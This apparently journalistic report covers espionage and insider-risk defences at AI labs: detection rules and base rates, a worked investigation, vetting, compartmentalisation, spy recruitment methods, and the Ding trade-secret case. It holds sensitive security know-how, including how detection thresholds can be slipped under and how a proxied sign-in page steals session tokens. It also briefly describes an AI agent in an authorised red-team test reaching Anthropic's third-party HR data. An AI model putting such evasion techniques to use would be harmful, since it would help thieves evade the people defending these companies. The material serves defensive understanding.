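User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software looks for people or devices that suddenly behave unusually. It first learns what is normal, for example that an accountant opens spreadsheets during office hours, and then flags the same account if it opens chip designs at night. Someone who has been spying since their first day may escape notice, because the software has learned to treat the spying as normal. AI companies probably have an additional problem, because their engineers run AI agents that can read thousands of files overnight, which looks very much like a thief collecting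 documents.

This software is only useful with good rules, which detection engineers write. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever someone downloads more than 500 files in a day from a project they don't work on. The engineer would test it on last month's logs and might find that it flagged 200 people because two departments had merged. Exempting those departments would let a spy in either one download files without raising an alert, and raising the limit to 5,000 files would miss a patient thief who stayed below it. OpenAI also expects the engineer to weigh preventive controls against "user friction", the trouble they cause honest staff.

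### How many alerts point to a real spy?

Very few, even with an excellent detector, because spies are so rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are spies. Its software catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags only one percent of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Spies | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 4,998 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 1.8 | 50 | about 52 |
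| Not flagged | 0.2 | 4,948 | about 4,948 |

The software flags about 52 people, of whom about two are spies, so the chance that any one of them is a spy is about 3.5 percent (1.8 divided by 51.8). Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Honest staff outnumber spies by about 2,500 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more alerts than the spies do. A company with no spies would still get 50 alerts, so the number of alerts is almost no help in telling whether anyone is spying.

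Better rules help a lot. If the software wrongly flagged only one honest person in a thousand, it would flag about seven people in total, and the chance that each was a spy would rise to about 26 percent. A second check can also help. If an investigator checked the original 52 against another source of evidence that also picks out 90 percent of spies but only five percent of honest people, about four suspects would remain, each with about a 39 percent chance of being a spy. But a spy would then have two chances to slip through, so the share of spies who escape would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

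That calculation is right only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, which they often won't. An engineer moving a project to new servers will download many files and may also work at strange hours, so both checks could wrongly flag her.

A company probably doesn't know its own version of the 90 percent figure, because it has caught too few spies to measure it. It can ask a trusted colleague to simulate a theft and see whether this triggers an alert, but this tests only the methods the colleague thinks of. False alarms are easier to count, and some are still useful. A few of the 50 people who were flagged but weren't spies may have been taking files to their next employer.

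An alert can therefore justify opening an inquiry but not accusing anyone. Having to check each alert is also why the companies need so many people. Suppose 45 of the 52 alerts take half a day each to clear up and the other seven take two working weeks each. That is about 92 days of work, and if the software produced as many alerts every month, the company would need four or five investigators for this alone.

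### One case from alert to outcome

The following case is invented, but its steps and types of evidence come mainly from the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise.

At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, the account of an engineer named Lena downloads 900 documents about a training method that her team doesn't use. Forty of them go to a private online storage account. The monitoring software raises an alert, and an investigator reads it on Monday.

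The investigator first needs to know whether Lena made the download herself. It came from her usual laptop and home connection, and whoever signed in used her security key. If the connection had come from abroad while her badge was being used at the office, a stolen password would be more likely, and the case would go to the engineers who deal with computer break-ins.

The access records show that Lena had permission to open the documents, because a manager had shared the folder with the whole department a year earlier. Many inquiries end around here, for instance because the personnel department confirms that the employee is about to join the team that uses the method. But nobody has planned a transfer for Lena.

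The investigator then looks at publicly available information, which the advertisements call open-source intelligence. A foreign start-up's website lists Lena as an adviser. She could be a spy, but she could also be planning to change jobs and take some useful reading with her, or she might have forgotten to tell her employer about a harmless side project.

**Preserving the evidence.** Lena could delete everything once she knew about the inquiry, so this work happens before anybody speaks to her. The company's lawyers first decide which devices the investigator may examine. A specialist then makes an exact copy of her work laptop and studies the copy, since working on the original could alter it. He also keeps a written record of everyone who has handled the laptop. This record, known as the chain of custody, lets a company show a court that nobody tampered with the evidence. Anthropic asked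 its 2025 recruit to develop procedures for it.

**The interview.** The investigator begins by asking Lena open questions about her work and her weekend, and only later mentions the download. This gives Lena the chance to explain it herself and gives the investigator a version of events to compare with the logs. Nervousness proves little, because most people would be nervous. Lena says that she wanted to read the documents on holiday. She hesitates, then adds that a friend at the start-up had asked how the method works, and she agrees to open the storage account. The investigator sees there that she shared all forty documents with him.

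**The decision.** The investigator writes up the findings, and legal and personnel staff decide what to do. They could warn Lena, withdraw her access, dismiss her or sue her. They choose to dismiss her and demand the documents back. The lawyers have learned that a foreign government fund owns part of the start-up, so they also consider calling the FBI.

OpenAI expects its senior investigator to work with law enforcement "when necessary", which none of the other five job descriptions mention. The FBI could get a court order for the friend's records from the storage company, which the employer can't do itself. But a prosecution might take years and attract publicity. The FBI might also prefer Lena to stay in her job for a while so that agents can see whom she contacts, whereas the company would want her off its network that afternoon.

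Companies sometimes decide not to report a breach to the authorities. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees but not the police, according to Huxiu, because the hacker had not taken data about customers or partners and its executives did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. The executives may have been right, but the FBI is much better equipped than they are to find out who a hacker works for.

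AI probably makes the middle of such a case quicker. Anthropic wants its investigators to use Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to speed up investigations and data analysis. For example, a model could write a search for every document Lena opened in six months and sort the results by time. The investigator would still have to check the important entries personally before confronting anyone, since a mistake by the model could get an innocent person fired.

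### Tracking hackers outside the company

Some staff look for outside attackers and never investigate colleagues. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer starts with the groups most likely to attack an AI lab and tries to find traces of them before they get in.

Suppose another lab warns Anthropic about a state hacking group that has been sending researchers fake invitations to a conference. An engineer looks up the web address in the invitation and checks which other addresses have used the same server, since the group may have prepared more fake sites there. If the invitation carries a malicious program, she takes it apart to learn what it does and where it sends stolen data. She adds these clues, known as indicators of compromise, to the company's detection software, so that it raises an alert if a company laptop contacts one of the addresses. She also searches the old logs, because somebody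 may have clicked on an invitation weeks before the warning arrived.

Security staff call this last step threat hunting. Unlike in ordinary monitoring, they start looking without waiting for an alert. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to look for insider threats in the same way, by piecing together small oddities that would mean nothing separately.

A detection rule based on a web address soon stops working, because hackers can get a new address within minutes. Their habits are harder to change. If a group always creates a second administrator account after breaking in, a rule that detects this could remain useful for years. Anthropic therefore looks for people who can tell a "durable" rule from a "brittle" one.

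The work also depends on other companies being willing to talk. Anthropic's engineer would exchange information with government agencies, industry groups and other companies, some of which may compete with Anthropic for customers. Anthropic also advertised for a more senior *Principal Threat Intelligence Lead*, with at least 15 years' experience and such good connections that "when peers get hacked, you know about it". Personal contacts are valuable because a company that has just lost data has good reasons not to announce it.

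Some hackers use OpenAI's own models, which gives the company's threat investigator evidence that most companies lack. If a group asks ChatGPT for help with a malicious program, OpenAI's records may show what the group is working on. OpenAI wants the investigator to combine such records with outside data, then disrupt the hackers and improve the safeguards on its models. Much of this work protects the hackers' other victims more than it protects OpenAI's secrets.

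Anthropic pays more for tracking hackers than for investigating staff. The lowest salary it offers a threat-intelligence engineer is above the $305,000 maximum for an insider risk investigator.

### Checking suppliers and factories

A spy who can't get into an AI company may be able to get into one of its suppliers. OpenAI asks its senior investigator to analyse its hardware and software suppliers for such risks. This probably means listing the parts and programs the company depends on, finding out who can alter each one, and working out which could do the most damage.

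These teams also have to protect routine office software supplied by other companies. Huxiu describes a test by Cathedral, a security company whose four founders used to work for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. As part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses, Cathedral attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel records, customer management and IT, but not Anthropic's own systems. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

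Anthropic replied that the test affected only "limited" systems and did not reach its model weights or code, which are its most valuable files. Staff may still be at risk, because salaries and job offers would help a foreign intelligence officer decide which engineer to approach and how much to offer.

OpenAI has a separate investigator for its unreleased hardware, and the job advertisement suggests that the company was still setting up this work. Suppose a factory reports making 200 prototypes and only 199 arrive. The investigator would compare the factory's figures with shipping records, visitor logs and records of who messaged whom. Someone may have miscounted, a driver may have stolen the device to sell, or somebody may have diverted it to a competitor.

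A delivery can contain the right number of devices and still have been tampered with, because someone could open a device on the way and replace a part. The person OpenAI hires would also investigate tampering and counterfeiting, and would write standard procedures for handling evidence and for deciding when a case should go to more senior staff.

### Vetting people before and after they join

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of spies these teams have to catch. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had strengthened its staff vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Anthropic told the same newspaper in November 2026 that its vetting was strict. The published summaries do not describe either company's checks.

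Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the security company Verkada and a former assistant secretary of state, has suggested what thorough vetting would involve. For companies whose work affects national security, he recommends background checks, a review of candidates' finances, social contacts and social media, and a lie-detector test if necessary, according to Huxiu. He would also repeat the financial checks after people have joined. (Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, so an ordinary company could not adopt the whole list.)

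Identity checks guard against applicants who use false names, which Anthropic says it has already encountered. Repeated financial checks might reveal an employee who was honest when hired but has since run into debt. A criminal record check is probably the least useful against spies, because an intelligence service would prefer to recruit someone with a clean record.

The law also limits how a company can use a criminal record. OpenAI promises to consider qualified applicants with arrests or convictions, as local laws in San Francisco and Los Angeles require. It may still withdraw an offer if the record bears directly on duties such as keeping information confidential.

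Vetting has a base-rate problem too. Many people have debts, and a large share of AI researchers have relatives abroad, but hardly any of them are spies. A company that rejected everyone with debts or relatives abroad would lose many good researchers and might still hire a spy. Anthropic doesn't exclude foreign citizens even from its security jobs, as it offers to sponsor visas for its insider risk investigator and its threat-intelligence engineer. But OpenAI's senior investigator must have a US security clearance or be eligible for one, which normally requires American citizenship.

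Anthropic expects its investigators to help teach other staff about security. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), companies such as OpenAI also train staff to recognise honey traps, which are romantic or sexual approaches made to gain information or leverage.

### Dividing up the offices and the files

OpenAI also tries to limit what any one spy could learn. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes the company's policy of "information tenting", which gives only the people working on sensitive algorithms and new products access to them. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, for example, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it.

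OpenAI also uses physical barriers. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners at the entrances to some areas, and computers that hold the most sensitive technology and never connect to the internet. Other systems can't reach outside networks unless someone has explicitly approved the connection. By November 2026 OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different entry rules, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. Meta goes further in one respect by barring employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building, which even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

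OpenAI reportedly sped up these measures after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believes was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. If that was the reason, the measures don't address the problem very well, because fingerprint scanners can't stop anyone from asking a public chatbot questions. OpenAI denied that it was responding to any particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

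Dividing up information makes investigations easier. An investigator might be able to interview everyone who could have opened a leaked document if that group is 50 people rather than 5,000. Alerts also become more informative, because someone trying to open a restricted project stands out far more than someone browsing a folder the whole company can read.

But it makes research harder, since people solve problems partly by hearing what their colleagues have tried. Some of OpenAI's staff found the early restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to Maginative, which also reports that OpenAI has since refined the system.

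OpenAI seems to have been slower to limit employees' access to its files than to its offices. Former employees complained that much of its research documentation was on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a site for storing code, where a determined thief could find it. The size and complexity of the main code repository may once have put off some intruders, as AsiaOne notes, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for AI companies to tighten controls on what employees can access after the arrest of the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

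Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that the companies will accept the delays. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI answers such criticism by pointing to its heavy spending on security. Both could be true, since a company can pay for turnstiles and investigators without slowing its researchers much, but every restriction on code and documents takes some of their time.

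## How do spies approach people who work in AI?

A spy who wants an AI company's secrets can apply for a job there or approach someone who already works there. News reports and court papers from 2026 describe methods ranging from false job applications to following people home. But there is less evidence than headlines imply that spies have used these methods on the staff of leading AI labs. Most of the well-documented targets worked in government, at think tanks, or at the data analysis company Palantir.

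### Applying under a false name

Anthropic's warning in the filing before its stock market listing is the clearest public statement that false applicants target AI labs. The company expects the attempts to continue, according to Constantin. Some attempts have almost certainly taken place, because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, but in the warning Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, who was behind them or whether anyone got a job.

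Some of these applicants may not have been spies. People also use false names to hide a criminal record, or to get a well-paid remote job that they couldn't get under their own. A false name would probably help an intelligence service more with a support or contract job than with a senior research post, because AI researchers tend to know one another and a stranger with no publications or former colleagues would attract questions. Leon Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, was a genuine employee.

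### Pressure on existing staff, and offers to them

Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could pressure its staff, but Constantin gives no example. A foreign government could, for instance, threaten an engineer's relatives back home. An engineer threatened this way would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Offers from talent programmes are better documented. In its indictment of Ding, the Justice Department described Chinese state-sponsored programmes that give researchers abroad salaries, research funds or lab space in exchange for passing their knowledge to China. Prosecutors said Ding wrote an application to one in Shanghai, promising his company's product would help China match international standards in computing power. He may have applied without any intelligence officer approaching him, in which case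 training him to be wary of strangers would have made no difference.

### Fake consulting work

*FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) describes a network of fake consulting companies whose websites the FBI seized in June 2026. The operators used stolen or invented identities and AI-generated photographs to make the companies look real. They advertised consulting jobs on LinkedIn and other sites, aimed at current and former holders of US security clearances. They offered recruits money for reports about their work and for sensitive information, and paid through cryptocurrency and online payment systems to hide their own identities. US officials say the operators had ties to Chinese intelligence.

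According to court documents summarised in IANS's *US cracks down on Chinese-linked websites used to target security-cleared personnel* (2026), the scheme began in November 2023, so it ran for about two and a half years. The jobs had ordinary titles such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant". Even a first report that contained nothing secret could get a recruit used to taking the money.

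Accounts differ on what the operators did next. Prosecutors said the fake companies persuaded US officials to sell information, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*. Magnier (2026), in *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials*, reports alleged blackmail. Both could be true, because someone who has sold one report can be threatened with exposure to his employer.

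The week before the seizures, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about the same method. They said Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as employees of private businesses or think tanks and pressing job candidates for "non-public" information.

All this was aimed at government secrets, so it is only weak evidence of a threat to AI engineers. The AI companies' new security staff are more obvious targets, since some used to work for intelligence agencies and may still hold clearances. But the method could also work on engineers, because investors often pay specialists for an hour's conversation about their industry, and an invitation to "consult" on AI chips would not look strange.

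### Romantic approaches

The most relevant public example comes from an engineer in Google's AI division who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. He said a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier in 2026, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). She told him her home town was close to his in California, and later invited him to lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy.

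A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, so the meeting probably took place, but this doesn't establish who the woman was. IANS does not say why Google suspected her or name a country she might have worked for. She may really have grown up nearby, but a home town is easy to find on someone's online profile and useful for starting a conversation. If she was a spy, the engineer reported her before she got very far.

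Spies often approach their targets online, posing as recruiters or consultants on professional networking sites. They may offer a job, a paid report or a trip to a conference, then gradually ask for more sensitive information. In 2023, the head of MI5 said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. He warned that technology companies, including those working on AI, were among the targets of state espionage.

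### Impersonation by email

In July 2026, someone posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, emailed several experts on AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, attributes the emails to a "China-aligned" hacking group that the company calls TA419.

*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes how the hackers first emailed experts an invitation to join an advisory committee or contribute to a report on export controls. They sent a link only after an expert replied. The link led through several other websites to a fake sign-in page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

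The false page was connected to the real Microsoft service. A victim could therefore type the right password, approve the login on her phone and notice nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the hackers would copy the session information, which is the proof that her browser has already signed in. With a copy of it, they could open her account without needing the password or the phone. (A physical security key usually prevents this, because it checks the web address before it responds.)

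In February the same hackers had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military's use of Claude, which was highly controversial at the time. Because the analyst didn't work at Anthropic, the company's security staff would probably not have seen the email unless the analyst told them about it.

The July campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters article. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking rather than "technology theft alone". Reuters independently identified one target, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre. He said the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he discovered the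 deception by checking with others in the field. Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers got into anyone's account.

Proofpoint linked the group to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, which matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. The targets are the weakest evidence, since many governments would like to know US plans for AI exports. Proofpoint did not directly tie the emails to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied cyberespionage and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese targets.

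Hackers from other countries use similar tricks. The law firm Paul Hastings describes an Iranian group that poses as journalists or scholars, sometimes inventing several people for one conversation. It also says that North Korea's Kimsuky group has posed as reporters to steal passwords from think tanks and academics. These targets did not work for AI companies either.

### Following employees home

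In November 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges including acting as a Russian agent and interstate stalking. The court documents do not name the company whose employees he allegedly followed, but Bloomberg and NBC News identified it as Palantir (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*).

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations against D'iu. His handlers allegedly recruited him through Telegram, and he entered the United States illegally from Mexico. He went to cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto and photographed employees' laptop screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees within range. It is unclear from the court filings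 whether the handlers obtained any data.

The handlers then began sending D'iu to employees' homes. They gave him profiles of employees, including one executive, that listed their addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses". He posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. On 3 September he followed a woman for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to lose him. He gave up after she called 911 and found a police officer.

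D'iu told the police he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. Investigators say he later changed his account, saying his handlers had told him that he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine. The foreign-agent charge carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have yet to prove any of the charges at trial.

The notes on employees' weaknesses suggest that the handlers were looking for people to recruit or blackmail. A list of home addresses would also be useful for threats or violence, especially against a company whose software Ukraine uses in the war. But it isn't clear that the handlers wanted to frighten anyone, because a woman who knows she is being followed will be more careful, and in this case she brought in the police.

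D'iu received only $45,000, in three cash payments of $15,000. The FBI says that Russian intelligence increasingly relies on criminals and other "disposable agents" like him. Such a person probably knows little about his employers and does them little harm if the police catch him.

Palantir's cameras had recorded D'iu's rented car outside the office on the days before the pursuit, but the police only started investigating after the woman called. The footage then became useful evidence.

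### Who stands accused?

China appears most often in these cases. The New York Times also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to IANS. In another case, prosecutors accuse three engineers of stealing technology from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran, according to JNS's *Grand jury indicts three Silicon Valley engineers in alleged trade secrets theft*.

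| Accused | Allegation | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| China | Fake consulting companies | FBI affidavit |
| China | Emails to AI policy experts | One security company's analysis |
| Russia | Surveillance of Palantir staff | Indictment |
| Iran | Engineers sent company data there | Indictment |
| North Korea | Hackers posed as reporters | A law firm's summary |
| Gulf states | Spying on AI companies | Press interviews and court records |
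| Corporate rivals | Spying on AI companies and pressure on staff | Press interviews and Anthropic's filing |

The indictments are the strongest items in the table because prosecutors must eventually prove the charges to a jury. Even a conviction in the Iranian case might not show that Iran's government asked for the data, since the engineers could have sent it there for their own reasons.

The case for suspecting Gulf states is weaker. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder is a Saudi citizen, but prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government, and he has pleaded not guilty to the one charge he faces.

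Corporate rivals get the least attention and may have the least need for spies. An AI company that wants to know how a competitor trains its models can offer one of the competitor's researchers a job. This is legal as long as the researcher doesn't bring any trade secrets, though it is hard to check what a person remembers.

### How common are these approaches?

There is no published figure for how often this happens at AI companies. The closest is an estimate from a member of Google's security team, who told The New York Times that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled over the last year. Without a starting number, we can't tell whether that means a rise from five to nine or from 500 to 900. The estimate also covers suspected cases, so it would include the woman at the gym whether or not she was a spy.

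Better awareness could produce the same increase. Suppose spies approach 100 employees each year. In the first year, 20 employees report it. The company then warns its staff about honey traps, and in the second year 40 report it. Suspected incidents have doubled, though the amount of spying has not changed. Google issued advice to staff in 2026, so better awareness may explain part of the rise.

The US government has more detailed figures, but they cover defence contractors and universities cleared for classified work, which report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. IANS gives the totals from the agency's last two reports, and the last column shows the changes calculated from them.

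| | Previous report | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contacts reported | about 32,000 | just over 22,000 | down about 31% |
| Incidents of foreign entities seeking secrets or technology | just over 2,700 | about 2,900 | up about 7% |
| Incidents per 100 reports | about 8 | about 13 | up about 55% |

The two totals moved in opposite directions, so someone could use the agency's data to argue either that the threat is growing or that it is shrinking. One possible explanation is that contractors got better at leaving out harmless contacts, such as ordinary sales enquiries from abroad. They may also have become less diligent about reporting, and the agency could then have missed incidents it would have caught a year earlier.

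Neither total measures spying on AI companies alone. A lab with classified contracts might contribute some reports, but makers of missiles, ships and radios also contribute them. The figures also stop at the end of September 2025, before the approach at the gym and the pursuit of the Palantir employee.

Arrests have increased too. FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau had made 167 counterintelligence and espionage arrests since President Trump's second term began, 53 percent more than in the same period under President Biden, according to Maxwell. These arrests cover every kind of target, and their number depends partly on how many agents the FBI assigns to such cases.

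Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell protection. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells companies intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries. Proofpoint sells email security and software for monitoring insiders. Both firms have a commercial interest in alarming customers, but they also see attacks that outsiders don't. Proofpoint's account of TA419 is more convincing than Strider's comparison because it includes technical traces that other specialists can check, and because Reuters independently found one of the targets.

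The known cases are probably also the clumsier ones. The Google engineer and Engler both felt that something was off. Some people approached by the fake consultancies went to the FBI because the payments seemed strange, and the Palantir employee could see the car behind her. An engineer who had lunch with a friendly stranger and suspected nothing would not appear in these figures. The true number of approaches is therefore probably higher than the number reported, though it's impossible to tell by how much.

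Approaches to AI staff have probably become more common, because their knowledge is worth much more than it was five years ago. The New York Times reached a similar conclusion after more than 20 interviews with former law enforcement officials, company employees and security experts. But interviews can't establish a rate, so "nearly doubled" isn't a reliable measure of the increase.

### What the companies tell their staff

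Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff in 2026, according to IANS. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. IANS does not say which company gave which advice.

OpenAI's training uses historical cases, according to The Korea Daily, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. In one, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women, and men, to find out what would tempt the diplomats. The Korea Daily also reports that leading AI labs require staff to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't pass on what was written there. Staff also learn to be careful with company-branded clothing, which could help a stranger in a bar decide whom to talk to.

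The advice about screens fits the evidence, since D'iu allegedly photographed laptops in cafés. The advice to avoid strangers at industry events is harder to justify, because researchers go to conferences largely to meet people they don't know, and most of those people are harmless.

Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, according to IANS. Such a policy would not have protected the Google engineer, who was in New York. It also doesn't account for spies changing the bait, as the Russians kept doing in OpenAI's training example. A married employee may be a better target for blackmail, because he has more to lose if his wife learns of an affair.

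To guard against fake consultancies, John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, advised "extreme caution" about online offers of easy income for vague consulting work. An AI company could help its staff follow this advice by asking them to clear any paid outside work with its security team.

Companies also prepare for approaches that succeed. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily, so a spy who recruited one engineer would still need to recruit or deceive another. Since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and the documents they open.

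The most useful advice may be to report anything odd, since nearly every case described here was discovered that way. That only works if employees trust the security team. Someone who has already had dinner with a suspected spy, or accepted a small consulting fee, will be reluctant to mention it if he expects to lose his job.

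## What have prosecutors alleged and proved in the Google and OpenAI cases?

Prosecutors have proved that Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer, stole trade secrets about AI computing, but not that he did it for China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Prosecutors have not yet proved anything in the OpenAI case. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, pleaded not guilty on 6 November and has not stood trial.

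### Three crimes that can look like spying

Between them, the two men have faced three different federal charges.

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Must a foreign state benefit? | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner | No | 10 years |
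| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, and knew or intended that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | The defendant must know or intend it | 15 years |
| Illegal interception | The defendant intentionally used a device, or tried to use one, to listen in on a private conversation | No | 5 years |

Theft and economic espionage both require a trade secret, so a defendant can win by showing that the information doesn't qualify as one. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that taking secrets to a private company in China isn't enough by itself to prove economic espionage, because the company is not the Chinese government. Prosecutors usually prove the link to a state with messages, payments or a documented relationship.

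Illegal interception doesn't have to involve a trade secret. A hidden recorder could be illegal even if it picked up only small talk. It could also be illegal if it failed to work, because the law also covers attempts. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to join the meetings in that room.

### What Ding took from Google

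Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential information to his personal Google account, according to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). He copied text from internal documents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

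He continued for about eleven months. By the time of the trial, prosecutors had counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government alleged that only 2,425 of those pages, about a sixth, contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China.

Those pages described how Google builds an AI supercomputer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The seven categories of secrets in the case did not include model weights.

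Ding had been looking for work in China since 2020. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Rongshu soon offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either company. Zhisuan wrote in one document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

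He also seems to have deceived his Chinese backers. Ding needed references to get into MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors said he created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, and used it to agree to a phone call with MiraclePlus. The next day he downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

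### How Google found out

Google's security staff first noticed Ding's activity in early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video. Ding said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying that he had deleted all his copies of Google's information, and Fuller closed the case.

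Ding was in China during the interview, trying to raise money for Zhisuan. A colleague in California scanned Ding's badge at the office that day, and also on 4 and 6 December, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague later told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work.

Three weeks after the interview, Google received a tip that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing in November. Investigators then reviewed his whole network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They locked his laptop and passed the information to the FBI, which searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

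It therefore took Google just over 19 months to discover the first upload, although the evidence was in its own logs the whole time. Google spotted the last and smallest batch of files by itself but needed the tip to find the rest, so The Next Web is only partly right to credit it with detecting the theft. Ding would probably have been in Beijing if the tip had come ten days later.

Google already had many of the protections that AI companies are now hiring people to run. It used data-loss prevention software, logged file transfers, limited network access for staff travelling to China, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding's badge trick should have triggered an alert if he was connecting openly from China, yet Google apparently learned of it only by watching camera footage after the tip. He may have disguised his connection, or an alert may have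 gone off without anyone following it up.

Fuller could have uncovered the theft on 8 December by checking older uploads as well as the recent ones. A search of Chinese websites might also have worked, because MiraclePlus had published a profile of Ding, including his work at Google, about two weeks earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, and an investigator who handles many cases of people saving their own work can't search the foreign press for all of them. But a thief would also have signed the statement, so it couldn't replace a check of the older logs, which would have taken little effort once the case was open.

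### Ding's defence

Ding's lawyers argued that he was an ordinary Silicon Valley employee preparing to start a company, and that the files were personal notes meant to help him remember his work. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury. "That is not a crime." Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them.

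Prosecutors answered that Ding's copying kept pace with his business. They said he would upload more of Google's documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail.

The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not protected them properly. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in published patents. However, the original indictment alleged that Google limited access to staff whose jobs related to the subject.

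The jury rejected this defence and convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, which the judge upheld.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

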